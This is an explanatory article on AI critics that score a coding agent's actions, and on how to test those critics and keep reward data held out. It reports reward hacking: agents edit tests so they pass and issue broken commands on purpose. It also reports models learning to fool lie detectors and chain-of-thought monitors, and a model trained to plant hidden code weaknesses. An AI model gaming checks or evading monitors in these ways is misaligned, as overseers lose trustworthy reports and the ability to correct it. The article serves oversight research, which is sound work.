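# Testing an AI critic and its online training loop with held-out and adversarially strengthened data

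## What is an AI critic, and what is being judged?

An AI critic is a model that judges what another AI model has written or done. It may give a score, a verdict such as "acceptable" or "bad", or a written critique that names a fault. Developers have built critics for summaries, answers to questions and, more recently, the work of coding agents, which are language models that read files, run commands and edit programs with little human help between steps.

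The term "AI critic" covers quite different systems. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a critic that reads the record of a coding agent's work and predicts whether the work succeeded. *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) pairs an agent with a critic that inspects the record every five or ten steps and writes feedback into the agent's context, while the agent's parameters stay fixed. The critic in *SWE-Critix* (2026) writes out its reasoning about a coding run before it gives a final judgement. How far to trust a critic depends less on its format than on how its judgements are used. They can advise a person, block an action before it runs, pick the best of several attempts, or serve as the reward from which the reviewed model learns. Mistakes do more harm when the judgements serve as a reward, because training carries them into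 the model's later behaviour.

### Why use a critic at all?

People cannot read everything that models produce, and they read carelessly when they try. Users of Claude Code, a coding agent that by default asked permission before running commands, approved 97% of its requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also hired 1,053 testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the company's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was studying its own product. The testers also worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs, so engineers protecting their own production database might do better.

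The other reason is that checking is often easier than producing. An agent that writes a correct change has to search among many possible changes, whereas a critic needs to find only one flaw to reject a change. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) describes an early test of this idea. It puts the idea as "Recognizing errors is easier than avoiding them" and compares it to mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to verify but may be slow to find. The researchers trained language models to criticise short summaries and showed human labellers eight model-written critiques of each one. These labellers found about 50% more flaws than labellers without help. Some summaries had been written to mislead and contained a deliberate flaw, which labellers found 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The people who wrote the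 misleading summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the help did not simply make labellers accept bad objections.

It is less clear how far this carries over to harder work. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) notes that people can evaluate a summary in about ten minutes, so the experiment did not cover tasks that people cannot judge. Saunders and colleagues also found in that paper that their models detected flawed answers more reliably than they identified the flaws, and that larger models did not clearly close this gap. Code gives some further support for the advantage of checking over producing. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues found that OpenAI's code reviewer recovered many known serious bugs with a small fraction of the computation spent on writing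 the code. But a critic needs to find only one flaw to reject an output, whereas it can safely pass the output only if no serious flaw exists. The advantage is therefore more certain for rejections than for passes, and a wrong pass is usually the more dangerous error.

### A coding agent retrained every night

Suppose a company runs a coding agent that takes 10,000 actions a day, such as reading files, running tests, editing code and uploading results. A critic scores 2,000 of those actions, drawn at random, as 1 for acceptable or 0 for bad. Every night the company retrains the agent on the day's scores, and the new version starts work in the morning.

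In reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward, the agent is called the *policy*, meaning the model that chooses actions and that training changes. The critic's scores are the *reward signal*, the number that training pushes the policy to increase. The *online training loop* is the repeated cycle, during deployment, of acting, reviewing some of the actions and retraining on the reviews. Its *latency* is the number of decisions the policy makes before a review of its behaviour changes it. Here the latency is up to 10,000 decisions, because an action taken just after the start of the morning is followed by almost a full day of others before the next update. Together, latency and the damage one decision can do limit the expected losses before a correction arrives. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) rests part of its argument for the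 safety of an AI research agent on this calculation.

Training "pushes" in a precise sense. In a standard formulation, which *SWE-Critix* applies to the training of the critic itself, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is the task, y is the policy's output and r(x, y) is the reward for that output. E stands for the average over tasks and outputs. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀, the model as it stood before this stage of training, and β sets how heavily to penalise the movement. The developer's intentions enter the formula only through r. If the critic gives a 1 to a bad action, the training treats that action as a good one.

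Loops like this already run commercially. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer with a reward based on what users do after the model acts. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. The paper describes no separate critic model, but the cycle is otherwise the same as the invented company's.

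### Misses and false alarms

Say that experts later go through one day's 2,000 scored actions and establish the right verdict on each. They find 20 bad actions and 1,980 acceptable ones. Setting their verdicts against the critic's gives four counts:

| | Bad action | Acceptable action |
|---|---|---|
| **Critic rejects** | 16 (caught) | 99 (false alarms) |
| **Critic passes** | 4 (misses) | 1,881 (correct passes) |
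| **Total** | 20 | 1,980 |

The *miss rate* (or false-negative rate) is the share of bad actions that the critic passes, here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The critic's *recall* is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate* (or false-positive rate) is the share of acceptable actions that the critic rejects, here 99 out of 1,980, or 5%.

Overall accuracy obscures both error rates. This critic gives the right verdict on 1,897 of the 2,000 actions, or about 95%, but a useless critic that passed everything would be right 99% of the time. Although the false-alarm rate looks low, 99 of the critic's 115 rejections are mistaken, because acceptable actions outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1.

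The two rates usually trade off against each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer with two stages. A quick filter that leans towards blocking runs first, then a slower check reviews whatever the filter flagged. The filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the slower check reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

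### The critic can fail, and so can the loop

In a miss like the four in the table, an engineer asks the agent to repair a program that fails a test, and the agent edits the test so that it no longer checks anything. The test now passes, so the critic gives the action a 1. Training on that wrong label overnight makes the agent more likely to make such edits the next day. The company can find this fault without running the training loop, by giving the critic actions whose correct labels are already known and counting the disagreements.

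A 20% miss rate does more harm when the misses are concentrated in one kind of bad action. If the critic misses a random fifth of every kind, a bad action gets an average reward of 0.2 and an acceptable one gets 0.95, so training still pushes the agent towards acceptable work. If all four misses are edited tests and the critic never catches this, editing a test gets a reward of 1 every time, which is more than acceptable work gets on average.

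A fault can persist through training even when the critic labels it perfectly. Suppose that when an upload to the company's own storage fails, the agent posts the file to a public website instead. Anthropic reports that its reviewer stopped an action of this kind inside the company. The agent does this twice a day, and the critic rejects every instance it sees, but it sees only one action in five. The chance that it sees neither upload is 0.8 × 0.8, so on 64% of days the training data contain no examples of the fault. On the other days, the data contain one or two zeros for these uploads among 2,000 scores, and the update may barely change the behaviour. A test of the critic's labels on such uploads would give a perfect result even while the agent kept making them. To find the fault, the company has to track the agent's behaviour from one version to the next.

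When training Composer, Jackson and colleagues at first discarded every example in which the model had issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model then learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. The developers fixed this by keeping the broken commands as negative examples. Later the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of the reward came from its edits and it could not be penalised for code it did not write. The team noticed the shift by monitoring how often the model edited code, and changed the reward. They do not report how often either behaviour occurred, so the cases show that such failures happen in production but give little indication of how common they are.

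A loop can also stall when the policy never tries the better action, because reward strengthens only what the policy does. Buhl and colleagues worry about a deliberate version, which they call exploration hacking, in which a model avoids a highly rewarded strategy so that training will not reinforce it. They write that they do not yet know how to rule this out.

### Training, validation and final test data

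Testing either the critic or the loop requires labelled cases that were not used in training. Machine learning conventionally divides data into training, validation and testing sets, and the EU's AI Act has adopted this division. Under the Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, training data are used to fit a system's learnable parameters. Validation data are used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its settings and learning process. Testing data are used for an independent evaluation to confirm the system's expected performance.

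The invented company's agent trains on the 2,000 actions scored each day. The company could set aside 1,000 other actions as a *validation set*, label them carefully and use them every week to compare versions of the critic. It could set aside another 1,000 as a *final test set* and use them only once, when deciding whether the agent may work with less human supervision. Both are *held-out sets*, and because the critic and the agent are both learning, the company has to keep these cases out of the training of both.

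Whether a dataset is a validation set or a test set depends on how the developer uses it. Before each release, Jackson and colleagues run the new Composer against a collection of evaluations and hold it back if the results are significantly worse. Because they do this several times a day, those evaluations work as a validation set, even if no version ever trains on them.

### How a safety reviewer differs from an ordinary classifier

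Formally, the critic is a classifier, like a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, and the table above would suit that program equally well. Unlike tumours, however, the agent changes in response to the program that judges it. Every night, training searches for actions that score highly, and it rewards an action that the critic wrongly scores 1 as much as one that deserves the score. Earning high reward through errors in the reward signal, instead of by doing the task well, is known as *reward hacking*. Because of it, a miss rate measured on Monday's actions applies only to Monday's agent, since by Friday the agent may produce far more of the actions that the critic misses.

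Even without any training, an agent's own words can mislead its reviewer. Anthropic therefore removes the agent's prose from its automated reviewer's input, leaving the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent cannot talk the reviewer into approving an action.

Bad cases are also scarce. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions but had only 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, because each required an agent to attempt something dangerous in a live session and a person to capture and label it. The 17% miss rate comes from those 52 cases, so one more miss would have raised it by about two percentage points.

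The right answer can be harder to establish than in the invented case, where experts supplied it. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, its reviewer had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. "Clean up the PR", for instance, does not plainly authorise an agent to overwrite a project's shared history. On harder tasks, even a careful expert may lack the skill or time to judge, a problem researchers call scalable oversight.

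Ordinary use of coding agents produces few labels. Wang and colleagues collected 151,837 segments of real work by coding agents, each running from a user's request to the agent's report that it had finished. For 6% of the segments, they could tell whether the project had accepted the larger change that included the segment, and for 4% they could compute how much of the agent's code survived into the final version. Both measures are imperfect guides to quality, because a project may accept a change after a person has repaired the agent's part of it, and bad code can survive because nobody looked at it. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks, where automated tests supply clean labels, did no better than chance at predicting these real outcomes. Their AUC, the probability that a critic ranks a random success above a random failure, was between 0.45 and 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5. Because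 the real-world labels are so noisy, these scores could reflect poor critics, poor labels or both.

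## Why keep some reward data out of training?

The reason to keep some reward data out of training is that a signal loses value as evidence once training has pushed a model to satisfy it. How much it loses depends on how easily a bad model can satisfy it. Holding data back has a drawback, though, especially when good labels are this scarce. If the company with the coding agent adds its 1,000 validation actions to the critic's training data, the critic will probably make fewer mistakes, and the agent will learn from a better reward. If the company holds them back, the critic stays as it is and the company gains only a measurement. The same choice comes up with whole signals, such as a second critic or a detector for lies.

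### Selecting on a test and training against it

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells an example that Matt MacDermott used in March 2025 to illustrate the argument. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) A developer has a list of ideas for training an AI model, but only 10% of them produce an aligned model, meaning one that does what its developers intend. The developer also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. But a small change to the parameters of a misaligned model that fails the test is enough to produce one that passes and is still misaligned.

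The developer can leave the test until training is over. It picks an idea at random, trains a model and tests it, and if the model fails, it throws the model away and tries another idea. Out of 1,000 models made this way, 100 would be aligned and 900 misaligned. Ninety of the aligned models would pass, and so would ninety of the misaligned ones, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

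P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.5

The calculation is shorter in odds. The odds that the model is aligned start at 1 to 9. An aligned model is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so a pass multiplies the odds by this *likelihood ratio*, which brings them to 1 to 1.

Alternatively, the developer can penalize models during training for failing the test. Training then finds the small change that lets each misaligned model pass. Nearly all of the 1,000 models pass, but still only 100 are aligned. The likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 1, so the chance that a passing model is aligned returns to about 10%.

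This second result is a plausible guess, which assumes that a model has to change much less to fake a pass than to become aligned. Nobody can work out in advance which path training will take, and the penalty might make some models better. The 50% follows strictly from the set-up, provided that the test's error rates hold for the models the developer actually tests. Selection preserves those rates if the test results don't influence how models are made. In practice they have some influence, because developers look at which ideas scored well and try similar ones, so repeated use gradually makes a validation set less reliable.

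In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained coding models against monitors meant to discourage cheating. Under the same monitor and settings, some runs produced a model that cheated in a minority of cases and others produced one that cheated nearly always, yet the typical monitor reading was zero in both. Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often each outcome occurs, but they do show that a developer needs a check from outside the training signal to tell the two apart.

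### What if the real odds are worse?

The numbers in the example are generous. If only 1% of training ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1:99 to 2:99. A passing model then has about a 2% chance of being aligned, which is too low to justify relying on it.

Selection is still useful at such odds because it lets a developer who detects misalignment discard the model and train another one differently. The argument was aimed at the narrower claim that the developer can only stop development, which is commercially unlikely, or train against the detector, which ruins it. Several weak tests can also add up to a strong one if their errors are independent. For example, seven such tests that each pass every aligned model and half of the misaligned ones would together raise the chance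 that a passing model is aligned from 1% to about 56%. However, only one model in 56 would pass all seven. Few developers could afford that many full training runs, and tests built by the same people on the same ideas are unlikely to fail independently.

The training ideas may also not be independent, which is a bigger problem for the calculation. Most of them come from a single research community, so if one fails for a deep reason, the others may fail for the same reason. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A pass on the first attempt still means a 50% chance that the idea works. But if the first attempt fails, that is evidence against the whole list, and a pass on the second only brings the chance back to 10%. After four failures and then a pass, the chance is about 1 in 6,600. Real lists lie somewhere between this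 case and full independence, so a developer should count the failures that came before a pass.

### When it is better to train on the signal

Developers already train on imperfect signals, including a judge's opinion of whether an answer looks good. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who argues that all training applies pressure to some stand-in for good behaviour, so anyone who wants to forbid one kind of signal needs evidence. The essay tentatively concludes that developers should train on some such signals, perhaps many, and choose carefully which ones to keep for evaluation.

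The odds calculation shows how this could pay:

odds of alignment after a pass = likelihood ratio × odds of alignment before the test

MacDermott's example holds the last term fixed, but training on a signal can change both terms. Suppose training on the test makes it worthless as a test but raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. Every model then passes and 60% are aligned, which is more than the 50% from selection. In this example, training is better whenever it raises the share above 50%.

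Training on the test might instill the intended behavior if it starts early. A weak model may be unable to fake a pass, so behaving as intended could be its easiest way to succeed, and the habit might last as the model grows more capable. By the end of training, the model could easily fake a pass, so the test would be useless for measurement, but if the habit lasted, the test would already have helped instill it. Whether habits last in this way has to be tested by experiment, because the algebra cannot settle it.

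Withholding a test from training also costs money. Only 18% of the models in the example pass, so the developer needs between five and six training runs on average to get one that does. A developer that can afford only one run has an 82% chance of getting a model that fails. Only about 1% of failed models are aligned, and a developer that releases one anyway has gained nothing by withholding the test. It is cheaper to try the ideas on small models first, drop the ideas whose models fail the test, and spend the money on the rest.

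In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied when training on a detector works. They built about 65,000 exchanges in which a model could answer truthfully or contradict information it had been given. Their lie detector was a simple classifier that read the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model. In the labels used for training, a lie that the detector missed scored highest, at 2 points, while the truth scored 1 and a lie that it caught scored −1.

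When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers and got almost all the lies past the detector. With a detector that caught 95%, a trained model lied in 8% of a sample of 100 answers. With a detector that caught about 70%, a heavier penalty for moving away from the starting model (the β in the training formula given earlier) brought lying down towards zero. DPO, which limits the model's opportunities to experiment by training it on ready-made pairs of answers instead of its own attempts, kept lying below 25% at realistic detection rates.

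The experiment covers a single dataset and one blatant kind of lie, and its starting model had already been trained to be honest. Cundy and Gleave expect the tipping point to vary with the data. Still, the invented company's critic, which catches 80% of bad actions, would be uncomfortably close to it. They also advise developers who train on a detector to keep some other monitoring in reserve. They relied on this in their own experiment, where they could tell the honest models from the evasive ones only because a separate judge, GPT-4o, checked answers to questions that they had kept out of training.

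Combining different signals may make evasion harder. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to plant hidden weaknesses in code. When training used only a monitor that read the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler weaknesses. When training used only a monitor that also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to argue that the weaknesses were harmless. When training used both monitors, reasoning no longer improved the model's success. The essay suggests that it might be safe to train on every available signal if the signals are varied enough. Commenters correctly objected that developers would need a held-out signal to tell whether the variety had been sufficient.

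Developers should withhold reward data from training when a bad model needs only a small change to pass, when they can tolerate rejecting models, and when training on the data would leave no comparable check. Training on the data is the better choice when the reward signal catches nearly all bad behaviour, the model stays close to a trusted starting point, and the developer has another good check that fails on different cases. The checks need to fail on different cases because an agent that learns to fool one critic will also learn to fool a second critic that makes the same mistakes.

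### The accidental grading of chains of thought

Developers have tried hardest to keep chains of thought out of training. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) described how a second model could read a coding model's reasoning and catch it subverting tests or giving up on hard problems. When the researchers penalised "bad thoughts", most of the misbehaviour continued and the coding model learned to hide its intent. This gave developers a reason to leave chains of thought out of the reward and use them only for monitoring.

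In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken this separation by accident. During reinforcement learning for several of its recent models, some graders (critics whose scores feed into the reward) had access to the chains of thought of the models in training. OpenAI found the mistake after it built an automated system to detect such exposure and ran it over past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, an affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* is an outside assessment by Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation that saw an early draft.

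OpenAI checked for damage in three ways:

- It compared graders that saw the reasoning with graders that did not. They agreed about as often as two graders that both lacked access but had slightly different instructions.
- It followed a monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found it fairly constant through the affected stages. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and saw no effect on the score. It did not repeat this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
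- It deliberately applied various amounts of such training in experiments and looked for changes in the reasoning. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accident had in any released model, and the properties that OpenAI examined did not change substantially.

OpenAI concluded that the accident was unlikely to have done much harm. It has also released datasets and code from its work on monitorability so other developers can run many of the same tests.

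Redwood's reviewer mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the accident would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was about effects too rare for these checks to detect. For example, a model's reasoning might mention a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader might lower the model's score only in those, which would be about 15 in every million episodes. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals without any other change in its reasoning or any change in the monitorability score. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this kind.

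The comparison of graders cannot rule out a small effect from access to the reasoning. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so a further 1% of disagreement caused by that access could go unnoticed. Even a small effect may matter in a very large training run. The reviewer guessed at a run of ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, of which up to 1.5 billion could have put some pressure on the reasoning. OpenAI treats the real scale as commercially sensitive. Its deliberate experiments provide evidence about the properties it measured, but a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might change faster or slower than those properties, and Redwood Research asked for experiments aimed at that habit.

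Even in this scenario, a monitor could probably catch a harmful action, because the model would have to reason about how to carry it out. The developer would mainly lose early warning that the model had bad goals. How reassuring the evidence is also depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. OpenAI added information to its post in response to Redwood's questions, but some claims still rested on unpublished evidence. The reviewer wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

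A policy of withholding a signal from training is of little use without automatic checks on what the reward function can read. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed for a long time. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, earlier error had exposed a smaller number of episodes in the training of Opus 4.6.

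Training can also affect a signal that no grader reads. In its review of the OpenAI accident, Redwood points out that rewarding a model's final answers can also change its reasoning, and that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit that model's faults. Either effect could matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an additional training stage that strengthens the statistical link between a model's reasoning and its output, without labelling any of the reasoning as good or bad. In three models whose reasoning had become less informative, this stage restored most or all of the lost monitorability. A developer who adopted it would still need a test of monitorability that the stage had not optimised, directly or through a close substitute.

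## How should the reward data be divided and protected?

If the company randomly selects which labelled actions to hold back, a coding agent's critic will usually look better than it is, because the agent repeats itself.

### Near-copies and the random split

When a test keeps failing, the agent may try almost the same bad edit six times. If a shuffle puts four of the attempts in the training data and two in the validation set, the critic can label those two correctly just by recognising them. Suppose the validation set holds 300 bad actions, and 200 of them have a near-copy in the training data. If the critic misses 4 of these 200 and 11 of the other 100, its overall miss rate is 15 out of 300, or 5%. But if all of next month's bad actions are new, it will miss about 11% of them.

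Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, measured this kind of score inflation by keeping the model and the data fixed and changing only the split. The model was not a critic, since it predicted which lines of code a project would remove, but its data were clustered in the same way. Gurov scored it by concordance, the share of pairs of lines that the model puts in the right order, where guessing gives 0.5. Concordance was 0.83 with a split by file. It fell to about 0.75 when all the lines from one commit (a single saved change) had to stay on the same side of the split, and to 0.72 when the model trained on the past and predicted the future. The model's inputs were limited to facts available when a line was written, so they did not reveal the future. The split by file gave a higher score because it put lines from the same commit on both sides, and such lines share their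 surroundings and often have similar outcomes. This is one researcher's preprint on one programming language, but *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) describes the same fault in popular datasets of security flaws, where random splitting had spread code from single commits across training, validation and test data.

Deleting exact duplicates does not fully separate training data from test data. *Idioms* (2025), which trains a model to reconstruct source code from compiled programs, notes that many copies of popular projects are older versions or contain small changes. It therefore groups similar repositories and keeps one from each group. It also keeps all the code from a repository on one side of the split, because a model can memorise a project's conventions and use them in the test even when no file appears twice. The paper cites an earlier finding that dividing a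 repository's code between training and test sets inflated results on a related task by 200–300%.

A company that already has a random split can check how badly it leaks. *Refnd* (2026) did this for models that predict how well peptides, short chains of amino acids, kill microbes. It sorted the test peptides by similarity to the nearest training peptide and found that the models scored much higher on those with a close match. In the invented case, the same check would separate the 2% miss rate on near-copies from the 11% on new actions.

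### Splitting by task, repository, date and agent version

The smallest sensible unit for splitting the coding agent's data is the task, so everything the agent did in response to one request goes on the same side. *Efficient Code Analysis via Graph Representation Learning-Guided Large Language Models* (2026), on detecting malicious software, follows a stricter version of this rule by treating a whole software package as one unit. It also removes near-duplicates before splitting and uses only the training part to build anything derived from data. For a critic, that last rule would cover the examples in its prompt, its list of dangerous commands and the score at which it rejects an action.

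Splitting the data by repository tests how the critic would do on a project it has never seen. This matters when the company takes on a new customer, but it is harder than most of the critic's daily work because the agent usually works in familiar repositories. A split by date, such as training on everything up to the end of May and testing on June, gives a fairer estimate for familiar repositories. One cut-off date is not enough, because in Gurov's study concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five dates, depending on which projects happened to be removing code.

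In *JavaVulBench*, Szolnoki and Antal (2026) scored small detectors of security flaws on several splits of the same collection of Java code. They used F1, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and runs from 0 to 1. UniXcoder scored 0.446 on the random split, 0.298 on unfamiliar projects and 0.171 on later flaws. DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B scored 0.341, 0.062 and 0.335 on the same splits, so the hardest split depends on the detector. The benchmark doesn't show that near-copies caused the drops, because the split with near-duplicates removed was equivalent to the random one at the similarity level the researchers chose.

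The data should also be split by agent version, because the critic has to judge the current agent's behavior. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that during training, a reward model judges only the current policy's outputs, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' outputs may be misleading. A survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), reports that one kind of reward model's accuracy fell by up to 7% when a different policy wrote the responses.

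The loss isn't inevitable. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on a judge's scores and compared those scores with an answer key the judge never saw. Across the 25,600 answers in a run, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the judge never scored the model's answers too high on average. But 100 steps is short, and questions with an answer key are easier to judge than an agent's work in a live repository.

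When the agent changes every night, a split by date can't show whether a drop in the critic's performance in June comes from the new tasks or the new agent. The company can separate the two causes by running May's agent on June's tasks in a test environment and having the critic score both agents' actions.

### Splitting by type of flaw and by grader

No developer can list every bad thing an agent might learn to do. To estimate how the critic would handle an unlisted behavior, the company can leave all examples of one known type, such as edited tests, out of the critic's training data and count how many the critic catches anyway. It should do this with a spare copy, since the working critic should learn from every known flaw. It should also repeat this with several types, because one may resemble another that stayed in the training data. Szolnoki and Antal held out whole families of security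 weakness this way. UniXcoder's F1 was 0.345, below its score on the random split but above its score on unfamiliar projects. A detector called CodeBERT dropped from 0.422 to 0.118.

A critic can also learn the habits of the people who label its data. Suppose one engineer labels all the data and thinks "clean up the PR" permits an agent to overwrite shared history. A critic trained on those labels will learn that opinion, and a test that uses the same engineer's labels will score it as correct. Held-out labels from other engineers would reveal the problem. But the critic might score lower on those labels only because the engineers disagree with one another, so the company should have them label some of the same actions and compare their labels.

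### A division for the coding agent

Say that the agent works in 50 repositories. Forty of them supply the training data. The company reserves the other ten, along with one task in every ten from the familiar forty, and divides its data like this:

| Part | Cases | Who may read them | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Training data** | Most tasks in 40 repositories, including the 2,000 actions scored each day | Everyone who works on the critic or the agent | Anything |
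| **Validation set** | 1,000 recent actions from reserved tasks and five reserved repositories | The labellers and a custodian outside the critic team | Rounded error rates for each critic version |
| **Final test set** | 1,000 actions from the other five repositories and from reserved tasks that began after developers stopped changing the critic | The labellers and the custodian | One set of error rates, for the people making the decision |

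The critic's daily sample of 2,000 actions has to exclude the reserved work, or the agent will train on it the same night. The agent still works in the reserved repositories but earns no reward there, so it may improve more slowly for the people who use them. Results on both held-out sets should be reported separately for familiar and unfamiliar repositories.

A random thousand actions would contain only about ten bad ones, so the company builds each held-out set from 300 bad actions and 700 acceptable ones. It collects the bad actions over several weeks or creates some of them by inserting flaws. The changed mix distorts the share of rejections that are mistaken, so the company has to recalculate that share for the real mix of 1 bad action in 100. The mix does not by itself distort the miss rate, which is calculated only from bad actions, or the false-alarm rate, which is calculated only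 from acceptable ones.

Developers can leak held-out cases even if they keep the labels from the critic and the agent. An engineer might read the 15 bad actions that the critic missed, notice that nine are edited tests, and add a line about edited tests to the critic's prompt. The next version will score better on those nine cases whether or not it has improved on others. Held-out cases also leak through written critiques of the actions, tables of errors by type, and rejection thresholds tuned on the cases. Engineers need to study mistakes, so the company should give them freshly labelled actions from the training repositories. If someone has to read a held-out case to fix the critic, that case should count as training data from then on.

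An online loop can also leak test data through its own logs. Running the agent or the critic on held-out cases produces logs that look like ordinary work, and if the nightly job collects them, the test becomes training data. The company should tag these runs and make the job reject anything with the tag. It can also put a canary string, a unique sequence of random characters, into the held-out files and search the training data for it. *Direction for Detection* (2024), a survey of automated vulnerability detection, reports that some benchmarks already do this. A canary string helps find copied files but not an engineer's paraphrase, so the job should also search for close matches.

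### How a validation set wears out

A validation set loses value with use even if all these rules hold. Suppose the company compares 20 versions of the critic on the same 300 bad actions, and every version has a true miss rate of 5%. Each will miss 15 on average, with a standard deviation of √(300 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 3.8. If the versions' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will show about 8 misses, or 2.7%. The company will pick that version and believe its miss rate is about half the true rate. A better version, with a true miss rate of 4%, would average 12 misses and usually lose to the luckiest of the 20.

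The winner would average 15 misses again on 300 fresh bad actions, so the company needs a final test set that it did not use to choose the winner. Real versions share training data and therefore many errors, so luck affects the choice less, and it would have no effect if all 20 made identical errors.

Besides producing lucky scores, reusing the held-out set can make the critic slowly adapt to these particular 300 actions if developers build each version on the changes that scored well. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) explains that once a team changes a model in response to a held-out score, the model is no longer independent of the held-out data, and ordinary error estimates rely on that independence.

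*Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (Feng, Pennello and colleagues, 2022) describes a correction for reusing test data on medical software that changes often. The tester rounds results to a coarse grid, so the developer cannot learn from small differences, and requires stronger evidence when the developer may try more updates. The usual correction is too strict when successive versions make many of the same errors, so Feng and colleagues extend it to allow for that overlap.

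### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, designed a way to answer many questions from one held-out set. Developers may study the training data freely, but only a program called Thresholdout can read the held-out cases. For each critic version, it works as follows:

1. It computes the version's miss rate on the training cases and on the held-out cases.
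2. It compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 4 percentage points, to which it has added a little random noise.
3. If the gap is below the threshold, it returns the training score. The developers learn only that the two scores roughly agree.
4. If the gap is above the threshold, it returns the held-out score with some noise added and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

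A version that misses 4% of the training cases and 6% of the held-out ones would probably get the answer 4%. A version that misses 1% of the training cases and 9% of the held-out ones might get the answer 9.3%, and the budget would drop by one. The noise hides the influence of any single held-out case, so developers cannot tune the critic to it. The technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for publishing statistics without exposing anybody's record.

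Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on data with nothing to learn. They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. They then built a classifier from 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both sets. It scored over 63% on both sets because they had also used the held-out cases to choose the attributes. When Thresholdout controlled access to the held-out cases, the same procedure estimated the classifier's accuracy to within about four points.

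The method also provably keeps every answer within a chosen margin of the true value, with high probability, until the budget runs out, however the developers choose their questions. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set. The budget, which limits how often a version may overfit, can grow almost as the square of that size.

These growth rates leave out large constants. For 20 questions, a margin of five percentage points, a 5% chance that any answer falls outside it and a budget of one, the formula in the proof requires about 4.5 million held-out bad actions. Using a separate fresh set for each question would meet the same requirements with about 27,000 bad actions in total, according to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average. Dwork and colleagues say they do not intend the proof's values for direct use, and their experiment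 worked with much looser settings. A company with 300 bad actions can use the same design, but the proof's guarantee would not apply.

Thresholdout also has a problem when the agent adapts to the critic, because its proof assumes that the held-out cases are independent draws from one fixed source, and the agent changes that source every night. Suppose the agent learns a new way to fake test results in June. The training and held-out cases both date from May, so the critic's scores on them still agree. Thresholdout therefore returns the training score and deducts nothing from its budget, while the critic misses every new fake. The held-out set is out of date rather than overused, so limiting how often developers consult it would not have helped.

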